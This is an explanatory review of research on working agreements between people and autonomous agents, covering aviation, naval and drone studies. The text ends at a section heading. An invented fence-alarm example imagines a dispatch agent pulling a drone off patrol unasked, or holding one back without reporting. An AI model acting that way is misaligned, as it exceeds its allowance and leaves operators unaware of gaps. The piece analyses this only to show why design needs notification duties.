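# Working agreements in human-autonomy teams: what the experiments show about team performance

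## What human-autonomy teams and working agreements are

In a human-autonomy team, at least one person and at least one autonomous agent hold different roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. An autonomous agent is a computer program or robot with some freedom to choose its own actions. Researchers have studied such teams mostly in simulators, where people fly reconnaissance missions with software crew members, make emergency landings with a program that suggests airports, or search for disaster victims alongside robots.

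A working agreement states explicitly and in advance who does which tasks, under what conditions, and with what duties to ask, report or hand the work back. Dutch authors call it a "work agreement". Human organisations have long relied on such agreements. For example, neighbouring air traffic control centres sign letters of agreement that set out how aircraft pass from one to the other, so controllers don't have to negotiate each flight. A similar agreement between people and machines is meant to spare the operator from deciding every case or guessing what the agent will do next, but experiments are needed to show whether it improves team performance.

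### What counts as a team

Later papers commonly take their definition of a human-autonomy team from the psychologist Tom O'Neill and colleagues, whose review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* covered 76 empirical articles. To count as a team member, an agent must have agency (a degree of self-government and self-directed behaviour), have its own role or tasks, and work interdependently with the humans toward a common goal. Researchers had been using the term loosely and confusing such teams with ordinary automation, and the field had to "draw a line in the sand", as O'Neill put it in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*.

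The definition also depends on how the humans see the agent. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) quotes the condition in O'Neill's review that "there is no HAT" if the humans do not recognise the agent as a team member. O'Neill concedes that the studies did not always establish how participants saw the agent, so some of the 76 studies may not meet the definition.

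Agency is the hardest criterion to apply. In another paper with the main title *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) compare an autopilot with an autonomous wingman. Pilots trust both with their lives. But the autopilot performs a rigid function that they can easily check, whereas flying with the wingman means giving up control and trusting it to help when needed. Lyons and colleagues also require more than O'Neill does. The machine must communicate, convey its intent, and share with the human an understanding of the task and the division of labour.

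Much of the experimental literature falls well short of that standard. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers on "human-AI teams" and found the label applied to setups as different as a face-recognition check at a door and an aerial photography mission with a crew of three. Thirty-four papers paired one human with one AI. In 18 studies, the human's job was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes nearly half of this literature as an "assistant" arrangement, in which the user always starts the action. A working agreement has little to settle there, because the machine never has to decide whether to act, report or hand the task back. Results from those studies therefore apply poorly to teams that need such an agreement.

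### Teammate or tool

Some researchers reject the word "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to speak of "supertools" instead. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) sets out the argument that calling machines teammates blurs responsibility and encourages designers to imitate human sociability, while calling them tools keeps attention on control and predictable results. Another critic, Advait Sarkar, quoted in McCarthy's *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), points out that nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration". Groom and Nass raised a different objection in 2007, arguing that machines lacked the robust mental models and self-awareness that a teammate needs.

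Defenders reply that critics confuse being a teammate of humans with being a human-like teammate. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes this argument, noting that people and animals make good teams and that calling an AI system a teammate implies neither equality nor a loss of human control. According to McCarthy, defenders also complain that the tool camp tests its case on digital cameras and GPS devices, which pose few of the problems that arise when an agent does complex work in parallel with a person. A third camp avoids the words "tool" and "teammate". It studies "joint activity" and measures the performance of the whole system.

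Users are divided on whether the technology they work with is a teammate. In one survey that Lyons and colleagues describe, about a third of workers regarded the intelligent technology they used as a teammate. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate. In *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams*, researchers tried to apply a standard human-team survey to mixed teams, but participants had trouble with items about effort and rewards. One objected that "non-humans lack intrinsic motivation toward team success".

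The dispute over team vocabulary matters less for working agreements than its intensity suggests. Shneiderman's main worry is unclear responsibility, and *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, which favours the team vocabulary, also insists on clear lines of authority. A written list of what the machine may and must do is useful to both sides. It may be most useful where users form their own ideas about the machine, and McCarthy advises designers to expect this whatever they call the machine.

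### Levels of automation, consent and exception

Before anyone wrote agreements for machines, engineers described the division of labour by level of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does and how much human approval it needs. The best-known scale, published by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, has ten levels. The experiment *Teammates Instead of Tools* used four of them in a task where one person oversaw four agents looking for targets. At level 1 (manual), the agents detected an object and left the person to identify it. At level 4 (advice), they suggested what it was. At level 5 (consent), they marked the target type and the person confirmed or changed the mark. At level 7 (veto), they marked the type and carried on, but the person could correct them.

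The last two correspond to what aviation calls management by consent, in which the machine acts only after the human approves, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the human intervenes. A distracted operator can hold up the work under management by consent or let a mistake through under management by exception.

The level of automation can change. With adaptive automation, the system changes the level itself. O'Hara and Higgins, in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, name poor task performance and high operator workload as typical triggers. With adaptable automation, the operator makes the change. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* compared the two in a driving simulator. In one version the car altered its steering response according to its position on the road, and in the other the driver pressed a button. Both kinds of change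 need care, and USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, stresses that pilots must keep track of the situation, especially during hand-offs.

Two agents at the same level of automation can differ in what they must report, what they must leave alone and what they do when they get stuck. A working agreement specifies these terms.

### The parts of an agreement

The table lists the parts, with an invented example in which an alarm goes off on a base's perimeter fence and a software agent can dispatch drones.

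| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Who has duties under it | The security operator and the dispatch agent |
| Task | The work it covers | Finding the cause of a fence alarm |
| Condition | When the terms apply | An alarm sounds and the operator has not taken the task |
| Permission | What the agent may do unasked | It may send a free drone to the fence |
| Obligation | What the agent must do | Once a drone arrives, it must inspect the alarm site |
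| Prohibition | What the agent must not do | It may not cancel other tasks to free a drone |
| Duty to notify | What the agent must tell the human | It must report a hostile target at once |
| Hand-back | How the task returns to the human | If no vehicle is free, it must return the task with the reason |
| Override | How the human takes control | The operator can recall the drone at any time |
| Revision | Who can change the terms, and when | The operator and the designer can change them between shifts |

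Suppose the alarm sounds while every drone is on patrol. An agent given only the goal "investigate alarms quickly" might pull a drone off patrol and leave a gap in coverage that nobody knows about. An agent following the agreement returns the task and explains why, and the operator decides whether the alarm matters more than a patrol.

The example also has a gap, because it permits the agent to send a drone but doesn't require it to. If a drone is available but the agent holds it back because of high wind, no term requires the agent to tell anyone, and an operator who has come to expect a drone may wait for a report that never comes. Turning the permission into an obligation would close the gap but would cause some bad flights. Extending the hand-back duty to every case in which the agent declines would close it without forcing those flights. Formal models of obligations and prohibitions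 can help designers find gaps like this one.

Aviation shows what happens when such terms are missing or wrong. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes flight computers that delete all the altitude and speed restrictions on a descent when the pilot changes the landing runway. Pilots do not expect the deletion and often fail to notice it, which is a reason to give the automation a duty to notify them. Pilots also need to know before an approach who has final authority and how to override the automation. At Nagoya in 1994, a copilot accidentally engaged the go-around mode of an Airbus A300-600, and the autopilot commanded a climb while the pilots were trying to land. The autopilot's design at the time did not let them overpower it by pushing against the controls, and they did not realize that they should disconnect it. The crash killed 264 people.

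### What an agreement is not

A plan sets out the steps for one occasion, with a specific drone, route and fence. A working agreement specifies who may change the plan, and it stays in force when the plan changes. An interface gives the operator information and controls, but the same screen could be used under management by consent or management by exception. Training builds skill and knowledge. It can teach people the terms of an agreement, but it can also improve their work when no agreement exists.

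Prohibitions are most similar to technical access limits. If the dispatch agent has no credentials for the patrol schedule, it cannot cancel a patrol, and the prohibition in the table adds nothing. Prohibitions matter for actions the agent can take. They are weaker than access limits because an agent can break them, but more flexible because they can depend on circumstances that software permissions do not capture.

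In practice, designers put an agreement on a screen, build some of its terms into the software and teach the rest in a briefing. If a study introduces all three at once, researchers cannot tell which one helped.

### Who writes it, and when

A designer can write the terms while building the system, which allows time for testing but requires the designer to foresee the situations the system will face. Olson blames the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 during a demonstration flight in France on preprogrammed flight limits. In Olson's account, the pilot was making a low, slow pass that the designers had not foreseen, and he could neither understand nor override the limits. An operator can instead set the terms just before a mission, knowing more about the day's conditions but usually less about how the agent will behave.

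Joint authorship is meant to combine the two kinds of knowledge. In *Team Design Patterns for participatory development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming*, Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx involve emergency workers in designing the team. The thesis *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* uses agreements to fit an agent's notifications and behaviour to the individual user. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* addresses its 24 guidelines to agents that run on large language models, their human teammates, the designers and the organisation around them. Teams can also revise an agreement during a mission, but a busy operator then has to remember the change.

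### What studies measure

Of the 76 studies in O'Neill's review, 70 measured performance, 39 workload, 24 trust and 23 situation awareness. Performance usually means task output (targets photographed, victims found), the time taken, or the number of errors. Improving one of these can worsen another, since a team may clear alarms faster by inspecting them less carefully.

Workload is how demanding the work is for the person. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, participants reported much lower workload under full automation than under the two settings that left more to them. But automation that lowers workload can also lower situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come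 next. Researchers can test situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking questions. The National Academies use the term "automation conundrum" for the pattern in which more, and more reliable, automation leaves its overseers less aware and less able to take over. In the task studied in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, people with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed.

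Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the agent, and a trust rating may not predict what the person does. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants complied twice as often with a drone route planner when it showed them the reasons for its proposed course changes. Trust correlated with compliance without the explanation, but not with it.

Preference ratings are an even less direct measure of performance. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, then had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents under that strategy. Each descent contained a conflict, either between the goals in an air traffic control instruction or in how the automation carried it out. The pilots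 often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected. The experiment shows that the approval step pilots wanted was a weak safeguard, but without a management-by-exception group it cannot show that consent is the worse strategy. Choice itself may add little. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting operators choose how much the system explained made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

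### The comparison that would isolate an agreement's effect

The ideal experiment would randomly assign teams to work with or without an agreement and keep everything else the same, including the agent, the task and the amount of training. Keeping the agent the same is difficult because an agreement can change what the machine does as well as what the human knows about it in advance. If one team at the invented base has a written agreement under which its agent sends drones without being asked, and the other team's agent waits for orders, the first team's faster response could be due entirely to the extra automation.

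A cleaner design would give both teams an agent that follows identical rules and show the rules to only one of them. The other team would practise with the agent for as long as the first spent on the rules, so that both had equal preparation time. A third group, whose agent waits for orders, would show how much the change in the agent's behaviour contributes. The researchers would choose the main outcome beforehand, such as the time taken to identify the cause of an alarm, and would also count neglected patrols. They would need to include some alarms that the agreement does not cover, because routine alarms alone would show the effort an agreement saves but not how it hurts performance when its rules do not fit the case.

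## Early agreements: delegation by plays and a Dutch naval experiment, 2004–2010

### The Basic Compact

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) made an early argument for giving machines working agreements, drawing on the study of how people work together. It named four requirements for joint activity: participants must agree to work together, be able to predict one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. The paper calls the agreement to work together the Basic Compact.

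People usually enter the compact without stating it. Each party accepts that it may have to put the team's longer-term goals ahead of its own immediate ones, correct misunderstandings when it notices them, and tell the others before it drops out. Coordination breaks down when someone abandons the joint activity without a clear signal. Drivers have such a compact about the rules of the road. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn others that the car has become less predictable.

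Automation often gives no such signal. If ice on the wings makes an aircraft's lift uneven, the automation can compensate without alerting the pilots. They may learn of the problem only when the automation is near the limit of what it can correct, and then take over late and unprepared. Designers usually respond by adding an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that these alarms tend to go off too early or too late. An agreement that requires notification doesn't remove this difficulty, because somebody still has to choose the threshold.

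Two of their observations suggest that explicit terms would help. Members of skilled teams learn to predict each other through long experience, and bureaucracies with high staff turnover use explicit procedures to compensate for lacking it. An operator working with a new software agent also lacks shared experience with it. Klein and colleagues also describe "policies", rules that limit what an agent may do and that people can change while the system is running, without rewriting its code. A policy makes the agent more predictable in the matters it covers and lets people quickly restrain an agent that performs badly.

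They were less hopeful about machines, and judged that no automation existing or expected in 2004 could take part in a compact as people do. They compared the agents they could imagine to a young child or a novice who takes instructions literally. But they thought restricted compacts designed for human-agent systems were possible. A working agreement fits that description because it spells out a few duties that people would leave unspoken and covers only the situations foreseen by the people who wrote it.

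### Evidence from human team charters

Klein and colleagues argued from theory and observation. The closest evidence on team performance comes from team charters, documents in which a human team sets out its roles, norms and procedures at the start. In *Laying the Foundation for Successful Team Performance Trajectories*, Mathieu and Rapp (2009) followed 32 teams of MBA students competing in a business strategy simulation. They assessed the quality of each team's charter, which covered how the members would work together, and of its performance strategy, which covered the task itself. They then modelled how each team's performance developed over time.

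Teams with good strategies outperformed teams with poor ones. The effect of the charter depended on the strategy, and teams with good charters and good strategies sustained the highest performance. But Mathieu and Rapp compared better charters with worse ones, and researchers can't randomly assign charter quality. Able and conscientious students may have written better charters and also played the simulation better.

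A much larger study, *Do Team Charters Help Team-Based Projects?* (2022), did compare teams with and without charters. It followed 8,556 students in 1,891 teams through an eight-week international business consulting project. Half the teams wrote a charter. Those teams worked together better than the others only in the first stage, while the teams were forming. They also reported more conflict, and charter use was not directly associated with the final report's grade. The proposed explanation is that members of teams without a charter developed unwritten expectations of each other, which worked about as well by the end.

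Aaron, McDowell and Herdman (2014), in *The Effects of a Team Charter on Student Team Behaviors*, studied the norms that formed in business students' teams under several charter conditions, and their results favoured charters. The evidence from human teams is therefore better for charters' effect on how teams work together than for their effect on what teams produce.

It is unclear whether a written agreement would be more or less useful in a mixed team of people and machines than among students. It may be more useful because a software agent does not pick up unwritten expectations over eight weeks unless someone has built it to do so. It may be less useful because people can learn an agent's habits by working with it, and because some of the benefit of a charter may come from the discussion that produces it, which an operator who receives a finished set of rules for a machine has missed.

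### Delegation by plays

While Klein and colleagues were describing what a compact requires, the researcher Christopher Miller was building software that let people delegate work to unmanned vehicles. Miller and Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist, set out the approach in *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*. They modeled it on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know their jobs and have some freedom in how they do them. In the software, a play is a named, reusable plan that a person calls to start a set of automated actions. It works only if the person and the machine share a model of the task and its subtasks.

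Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. The operator chooses a play, such as "Airfield Denial", and the software supplies a template with a flight in, an attack, a flight out and possibly an attack on air defences. The operator must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press a button to have an automated planner complete the rest, or specify more details, such as whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed. A workable plan for several aircraft took as few as five selections. If the operator asks for something impossible, such as a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reports that it can't produce a plan.

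In Miller's account, the supervisor keeps overall responsibility and gives the subordinate limited authority to act. The broader that authority, the more work the supervisor saves. Miller distinguishes five ways of delegating, each with a matching duty for the subordinate. The table applies them to the invented security base from the introduction, where a software agent can send drones to investigate a fence alarm.

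| The supervisor gives | The subordinate's duty | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Reach it by any available means, or report that it cannot | Find out what set off the alarm |
| A plan | Carry out the steps whatever the result, or report that it cannot | Fly to the fence, circle the site and return |
| Something to avoid | Avoid it, or report that it cannot | Do not take a drone off patrol |
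| Something to include | Do it, or report that it cannot | Photograph the gate on the way |
| A policy, meaning a set of priorities | Make the choices that score best under it | Identifying a person matters more than saving battery |

The first four duties include the signal that the Basic Compact requires from a party that can't do its part, but the fifth doesn't. An agent given only a list of priorities could keep choosing the best of steadily worsening options without being required to report to anyone, so a designer who delegates by policy would have to add the duty to report separately.

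The prototype handled plans and things to include. Miller expected the same design could also handle goals and things to avoid. Miller also described a separate system that used policies to allocate battlefield communications bandwidth according to a commander's priorities. Neither system was complete.

A play resembles a working agreement in that both sides know the roles before the action starts. But somebody has to call a play, whereas an agreement's terms can take effect when an alarm sounds, whether or not the operator is paying attention. This distinction is less sharp in later work, such as NASA's studies of agreed plays in aviation.

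### The RoboFlag experiments

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple version of the playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. Depending on the condition, participants could direct the robots through plays, steer them manually by setting waypoints, or do both.

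In the first of three experiments, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. The delegation interface raised the share of missions that succeeded and shortened the time they took. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control as they saw fit, although they reported slightly higher workload. The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands could be and in whether a participant could assign a play to one robot or to several at once. The flexible interfaces produced better performance than the restricted ones with four robots, but not with eight.

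Parasuraman and colleagues' results support delegation, but the third suggests a drawback of flexible interfaces. The operator has to decide how to give each command as well as which command to give, and controlling eight robots may leave too little time for that extra decision. If so, flexibility helps least when the operator is overloaded and most needs help. A working agreement might help more in those situations because some of the decisions are made before the mission, but Parasuraman and colleagues did not test this.

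The experiments also can't separate the effect of a shared plan from that of the extra automation, since an operator who sets waypoints by hand has neither. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, called the evidence for delegation preliminary and wanted to know whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a contractor working on delegation interfaces, said there was little research on people supervising unmanned vehicles.

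### Who should change the level of automation

Delegation by plays is a form of adaptable automation, since the operator chooses when to call a play. In adaptive automation, the machine decides when to help. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the choice between the two as a trade-off. Making the decision adds to the operator's workload, but leaving it to the machine makes the machine's behaviour harder to predict, and skilled operators may refuse to accept a computer's authority over when they get help.

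They suggested several ways to avoid this in military systems. Before the mission, operators could specify the conditions under which automation would take over a task, as the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for US Army helicopter pilots, already allowed. During the mission, the software could ask permission before taking over, or announce that it would do so unless the operator objected. Only certain safety responses would go ahead without permission.

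A group of Dutch researchers was working on a similar compromise for warships. In their system, the machine could raise its own level of automation during a mission, but only within limits the user had set beforehand. They called these limits working agreements.

### Two views of every track

Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009) presented the framework in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*. They were concerned that navies wanted smaller crews to handle more information. People could be overwhelmed in busy periods, and in quiet ones they could lose the awareness they would need if they had to step in. A combat management system is the software that the crew in a ship's command centre uses to follow and respond to what is happening around the ship. Its basic unit is the track, a record of an aircraft, ship or other outside object.

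For each track, the crew works out what type of object it is (classification), decides whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile (identification), judges how dangerous it is, watches its behaviour and, if necessary, uses weapons against it. De Greef and Arciszewski (2009) explain in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that the designers divided work by track because dividing it by task had proved difficult. Identification as a whole is too large a unit to hand over, but the job of identifying six particular airliners can pass from the officer to the machine and back.

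The officer and the machine also work on the tracks at the same time. Their conclusions are stored separately, so the system always holds two views of the situation. The machine keeps its view up to date even when the officer is dealing with the same track, which is why Arciszewski and colleagues describe it as a "virtual team member". This also makes a change of level simple, because the system only has to start using conclusions the machine has already reached.

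There are four levels. Suppose a frigate's radar picks up an aircraft in a civilian air lane, and the officer labels it neutral. Some minutes later, the aircraft leaves the lane and descends toward the ship. The officer is busy with a group of small boats and doesn't update the label. The machine, using the new course and height, now classes the aircraft as suspect.

At the lowest level, ADVICE, the officer's label takes effect. The officer can press a key to see the machine's label, but nothing prompts them to do so. At the next level, CONSENT, the machine signals that the two labels differ, but the aircraft stays officially neutral unless the officer changes its label. At VETO, the machine's label takes effect and the machine alerts the officer, who can reverse it. At SYSTEM, the highest level, the machine's label takes effect without an alert, and the officer finds out only by looking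 at the track.

The important step is from CONSENT to VETO, because from VETO onward, if the officer isn't paying attention, the machine's label stays in place instead of an outdated one.

### What the agreements did

In this system, the user set a lower and an upper limit on the level of automation in advance, in a working agreement. Arciszewski and colleagues wanted to prevent the machine from taking over responsibility that the user had not meant to give it, and they expected this to make users more willing to accept the system.

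In the example, the officer might set the limits for identifying aircraft at CONSENT and VETO. The lower limit then obliges the machine to signal any disagreement, and the upper limit prohibits it from changing a label without telling the officer. The machine has permission to move up or down between these limits. For the use of weapons, the officer might set both limits at ADVICE, so that the machine could not fire even during overload.

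These agreements cover only some of the parts listed in the introduction. They limit what the machine may do, and their levels include a duty to notify. But a pair of limits can't express a condition such as "only if the aircraft is not answering the radio", and it doesn't require the machine to give a reason when it hands a track back. Because the form is simple, an officer can set the limits quickly and remember them.

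Experiments on decision aids give some guidance on where the upper limit should be. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe one by Rovira and colleagues in which participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to fight it. The automation gave some participants only relevant information, such as distances. It gave others recommendations, which were correct either 80% or 60% of the time. Correct recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. When a recommendation was wrong, accuracy fell sharply, especially with the more reliable aid, because people had less reason to check it. Mistakes in the information-only version did not reduce accuracy as much.

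On that evidence, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended high automation for gathering and analysing information and only moderate automation for decisions. For a warship, this would mean a higher limit for classification than for engagement. The evidence also exposes a weakness of VETO. The Dutch system raised the level of automation when the officer was overloaded and so had the least time to check what the machine had done. Olson and Sarter asked airline pilots to approve the automation's actions in advance, and the pilots missed conflicts most often under time pressure. An officer who has to catch a mistake after the fact is unlikely to do better.

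### When the machine steps in

The limits set how far the level may move, but a separate trigger has to move it. De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish two kinds of help with different triggers.

Local aiding deals with a single track that the officer has missed or put off. It is usually triggered when the track reaches a set distance from the ship, because distance is a good proxy for the time left to act. Such distances include the identification safety range, by which the crew should have identified every track; the distance by which they should have engaged a hostile missile; and the minimum range of a weapon, inside which it is useless. An officer who isn't overloaded may still need local aiding if distracted or fixated on something else. De Greef and Arciszewski regard it as a safety net that should rarely be used.

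Global aiding helps an officer who has too much to do. The machine takes over the tracks that the officer can give up with the least loss of situation awareness. In the example, these might be airliners keeping to their lanes. When the workload drops, the machine gives the tracks back, because an operator's attention can also slip when there is too little to do.

The agreement applies in both cases and can prevent the machine from helping. If the officer has set the upper limit for identification at CONSENT, the machine can't relabel the descending aircraft when it crosses the safety range. It can only signal again to an officer who has already failed to respond to a signal. An overloaded officer with the same limit gets no relief from identification, so a cautious agreement can withhold help when the officer is busiest.

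### Detecting overload

Overload is harder to define than a critical range. Asking officers to report overload adds a task that they would probably neglect at that moment. Body measurements such as heart rate lag behind events and can indicate great effort in someone who is still performing well. So the designers decided to monitor how the officer responded to the machine's signals.

De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, tested this on recordings from an earlier trial with eight Dutch warfare officers. For one officer, they calculated an average response time of 32.9 seconds over three scenarios and added the standard error of about 3 seconds to get a threshold of 35.9 seconds. A slower response would suggest that the officer needed help.

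In one scenario, the officer received 21 signals. Seven responses were slower than the threshold, twelve were faster than the normal band, and only two fell within it. A trigger that goes off for a third of all signals is probably too sensitive. Using the standard error helps explain this, because it measures uncertainty about the average rather than how much individual responses normally vary. The signals were also unevenly spaced, with one gap of more than seven minutes in which the method had no data. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that response times needed support from other information.

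They therefore built a hybrid trigger that combined response times with the number of differences between the officer's view and the machine's, since a growing number suggests that the officer is falling behind. The trigger also used the total number of tracks, and the number that were unknown, suspect or hostile, to estimate how demanding the situation was, because an unknown track takes more thought than a friendly one.

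In a check on that estimate, 18 university students worked at a simplified naval workstation in three scenarios, with 9, 19 and 34 tracks. They rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose clearly from each scenario to the next. This supports using the number of tracks as a measure of load. But the scenarios with more tracks also had more hostile behavior, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the workload.

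### The evaluation with naval officers

The main test had eight participants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, four warfare officers and four assistants, all with several years of operational experience. In the set-up De Greef and Arciszewski describe, each participant sat at a workstation with four touch screens, connected to a simulated combat management system on a simulated ship. The participants had to identify the contacts around the ship, defend it, steer it and direct a helicopter. Members of the research staff played the helicopter crew, the coastguard and the rest of the ship's personnel.

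The participants received explanation and training on the first day. On the second day they ran scenarios of about 20 minutes, which the researchers had developed with naval experts and designed to be demanding. Two scenarios involved fairly traditional air and surface warfare. The other two involved smuggling among civilian traffic, with the possibility of a terrorist attack. The researchers compared an adaptive mode, in which the machine could take over work, with a non-adaptive mode, in which it could not. Performance was clearly better in the adaptive mode, but ratings of workload and trust did not differ.

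De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx published the evaluation in 2010 as *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*. It reports the overall gain as an "efficiency effect of 60%", rising to 65% in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios, presumably the ones with smugglers. It reports no negative side effects.

The abstract does not define efficiency, so the figure is hard to interpret. The system logged two measures, the number of tracks handled and the reaction time to signals. If efficiency means tracks handled, a 60% gain would mean 32 tracks instead of 20 in the same period. If it means that reaction times fell by 60%, a response that used to take 30 seconds would take 12, which is two and a half times as fast. Neither measure shows whether the identifications were correct. The number of tracks handled will also rise almost automatically when a machine takes over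 some of them, which benefits the ship but doesn't mean that the officer worked any better.

The lack of a difference in workload also needs careful interpretation. In the non-adaptive runs, the smuggling scenarios contained more ambiguous tracks than the warfare scenarios. Participants responded more slowly and left more signals waiting in the smuggling scenarios, yet they rated their workload about the same in both. De Greef and Arciszewski think participants kept their effort at a comfortable level by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of leaving other contacts unidentified. One participant admitted that he should have rated his workload at the maximum for much of the time, because he had not finished all the work.

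If people hold their effort steady in this way, better automation will lead to more work done rather than lower ratings. The results of the adaptive mode fit that pattern, but they also fit the simpler explanation that eight people are too few to reveal a modest change in workload or trust.

### How much the agreements contributed

The officers could also use the machine's second view of the situation and its signals in the non-adaptive mode, so these can't explain the gain. The adaptive mode differed in that the machine took over work when the officer fell behind. The agreed limits were part of the same framework, but the experiment did not compare adaptive automation with and without them. The 2010 article presents the division of work by track and the hybrid trigger as its additions to earlier theory.

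Adaptive automation can also help without an agreement. In an experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, participants supervised an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle while answering messages and watching a map for changes. In one condition, they identified targets themselves. In another, software always did it for them. In the third, the software took over only if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. Participants with either kind of automation noticed more changes and reported lower workload than those without it, and they noticed the most when the help was adaptive. Nobody in the experiment set any limits in advance, so adaptive automation alone could account for a large part of the Dutch gain, possibly all of it.

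There is also reason to doubt that the limits made the officers faster. An upper limit can only stop the machine from taking over tracks it would otherwise have taken, so its direct effect on the number of tracks handled is zero or negative. A lower limit could speed up the work by guaranteeing a minimum of help, but a designer could set the same minimum without asking the officer.

Limits could still improve performance indirectly. Officers who know that the machine will never relabel an aircraft without telling them may spend less time checking on it and be willing to leave the adaptive mode on. Trust ratings might have reflected some of this, but they were the same in both modes. To test for the effect, researchers would have to give two groups of officers the same adaptive system and let only one group set limits, leaving the other with the full range from ADVICE to SYSTEM. They would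 need to count wrong identifications as well as tracks handled, because the main purpose of an upper limit is to stop an overconfident machine from acting on its mistakes.

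## NASA's studies of agreed plays in aviation

Two years after the Dutch naval evaluation appeared, NASA began to study whether an airliner could fly with one pilot instead of two. NASA wanted to save money and prepare for a possible pilot shortage. At a meeting in spring 2012, participants repeatedly raised two obstacles. One pilot would have to do the work of two, and nobody else in the cockpit could catch that pilot's mistakes or take over. Help could come from automation, people on the ground, or both.

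NASA's plan paired the lone pilot with a ground operator, similar to an airline dispatcher, who would watch many flights and help when one ran into trouble. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Automation Teaming*, describe the six experiments that followed. In the first, ten two-pilot crews handled diversions both side by side and from separate stations. Pilots in the same cockpit can settle with a nod or a few words who is flying, who is entering an altitude and whether the other has finished a task. When separated, the pilots became less sure of these things.

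In the second experiment, with 18 crews, the researchers added indicators that showed who was responsible for what. Crews with the indicators communicated more and shared more of the information they needed for decisions. But when a captain asked for help, the ground operator stopped rerouting other aircraft. The researchers concluded that operators helping one aircraft should hand their other aircraft to colleagues.

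The third experiment, with 35 airline pilots, compared two ways of organising that help. In one, the operator watched a group of flights and, when one had a problem, handed off the others and acted as first officer for that flight. In the other, a specialist who knew nothing about the flight took it over after a brief message. Performance did not differ. This was the only one of the six experiments to compare two divisions of work fixed in advance, and the work was divided between people.

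By the fourth experiment, software was monitoring the fleet and ranking airports for diversions. Five dispatchers and five pilots found it useful but had trouble with its risk ratings. One participant did not know whether the software prioritized weather, distance or time, so relied more on personal judgement. Complaints like this led NASA to try to make the automation behave more like a teammate.

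### Three design principles

The researchers borrowed from crew resource management, the model of teamwork that aviation has developed over several decades. They settled on three principles:

- **Two-way communication:** the person and the automation can each contribute information and discuss goals in a language both can use.
- **Transparency:** the operator can see why the automation recommends something.
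- **Operator direction:** the person decides how to divide the work, mainly by calling plays.

NASA adopted Miller and Parasuraman's idea of plays and made the division of work an explicit part of each play. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station*, Ho, Johnson and colleagues (2017) define a play as a plan that contains the goals, the tasks and a strategy for allocating those tasks in a particular situation.

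*Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)* (Shively, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) describes an emergency in which a play could reduce how much the pilot has to say to the automation. An aircraft flying from San Francisco to Boston develops a fuel imbalance, and the automation alerts the pilot and the dispatcher. The pilot asks for a diagnosis and learns that the left tank is leaking. The pilot then tells the agent to manage the fuel, and it draws from the left tank first. The dispatcher sends a new flight plan, which the pilot checks and accepts. The pilot asks the agent to arrange the diversion with air traffic control, then tells it to carry out the plan. In all, the pilot makes four separate requests to the automation. A play could combine several of them in one call, provided the pilot already knew which steps the agent would take.

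NASA later extended the list. By 2021, Shively, in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, had added shared situation awareness and meaningful human control.

### An airport closure, step by step

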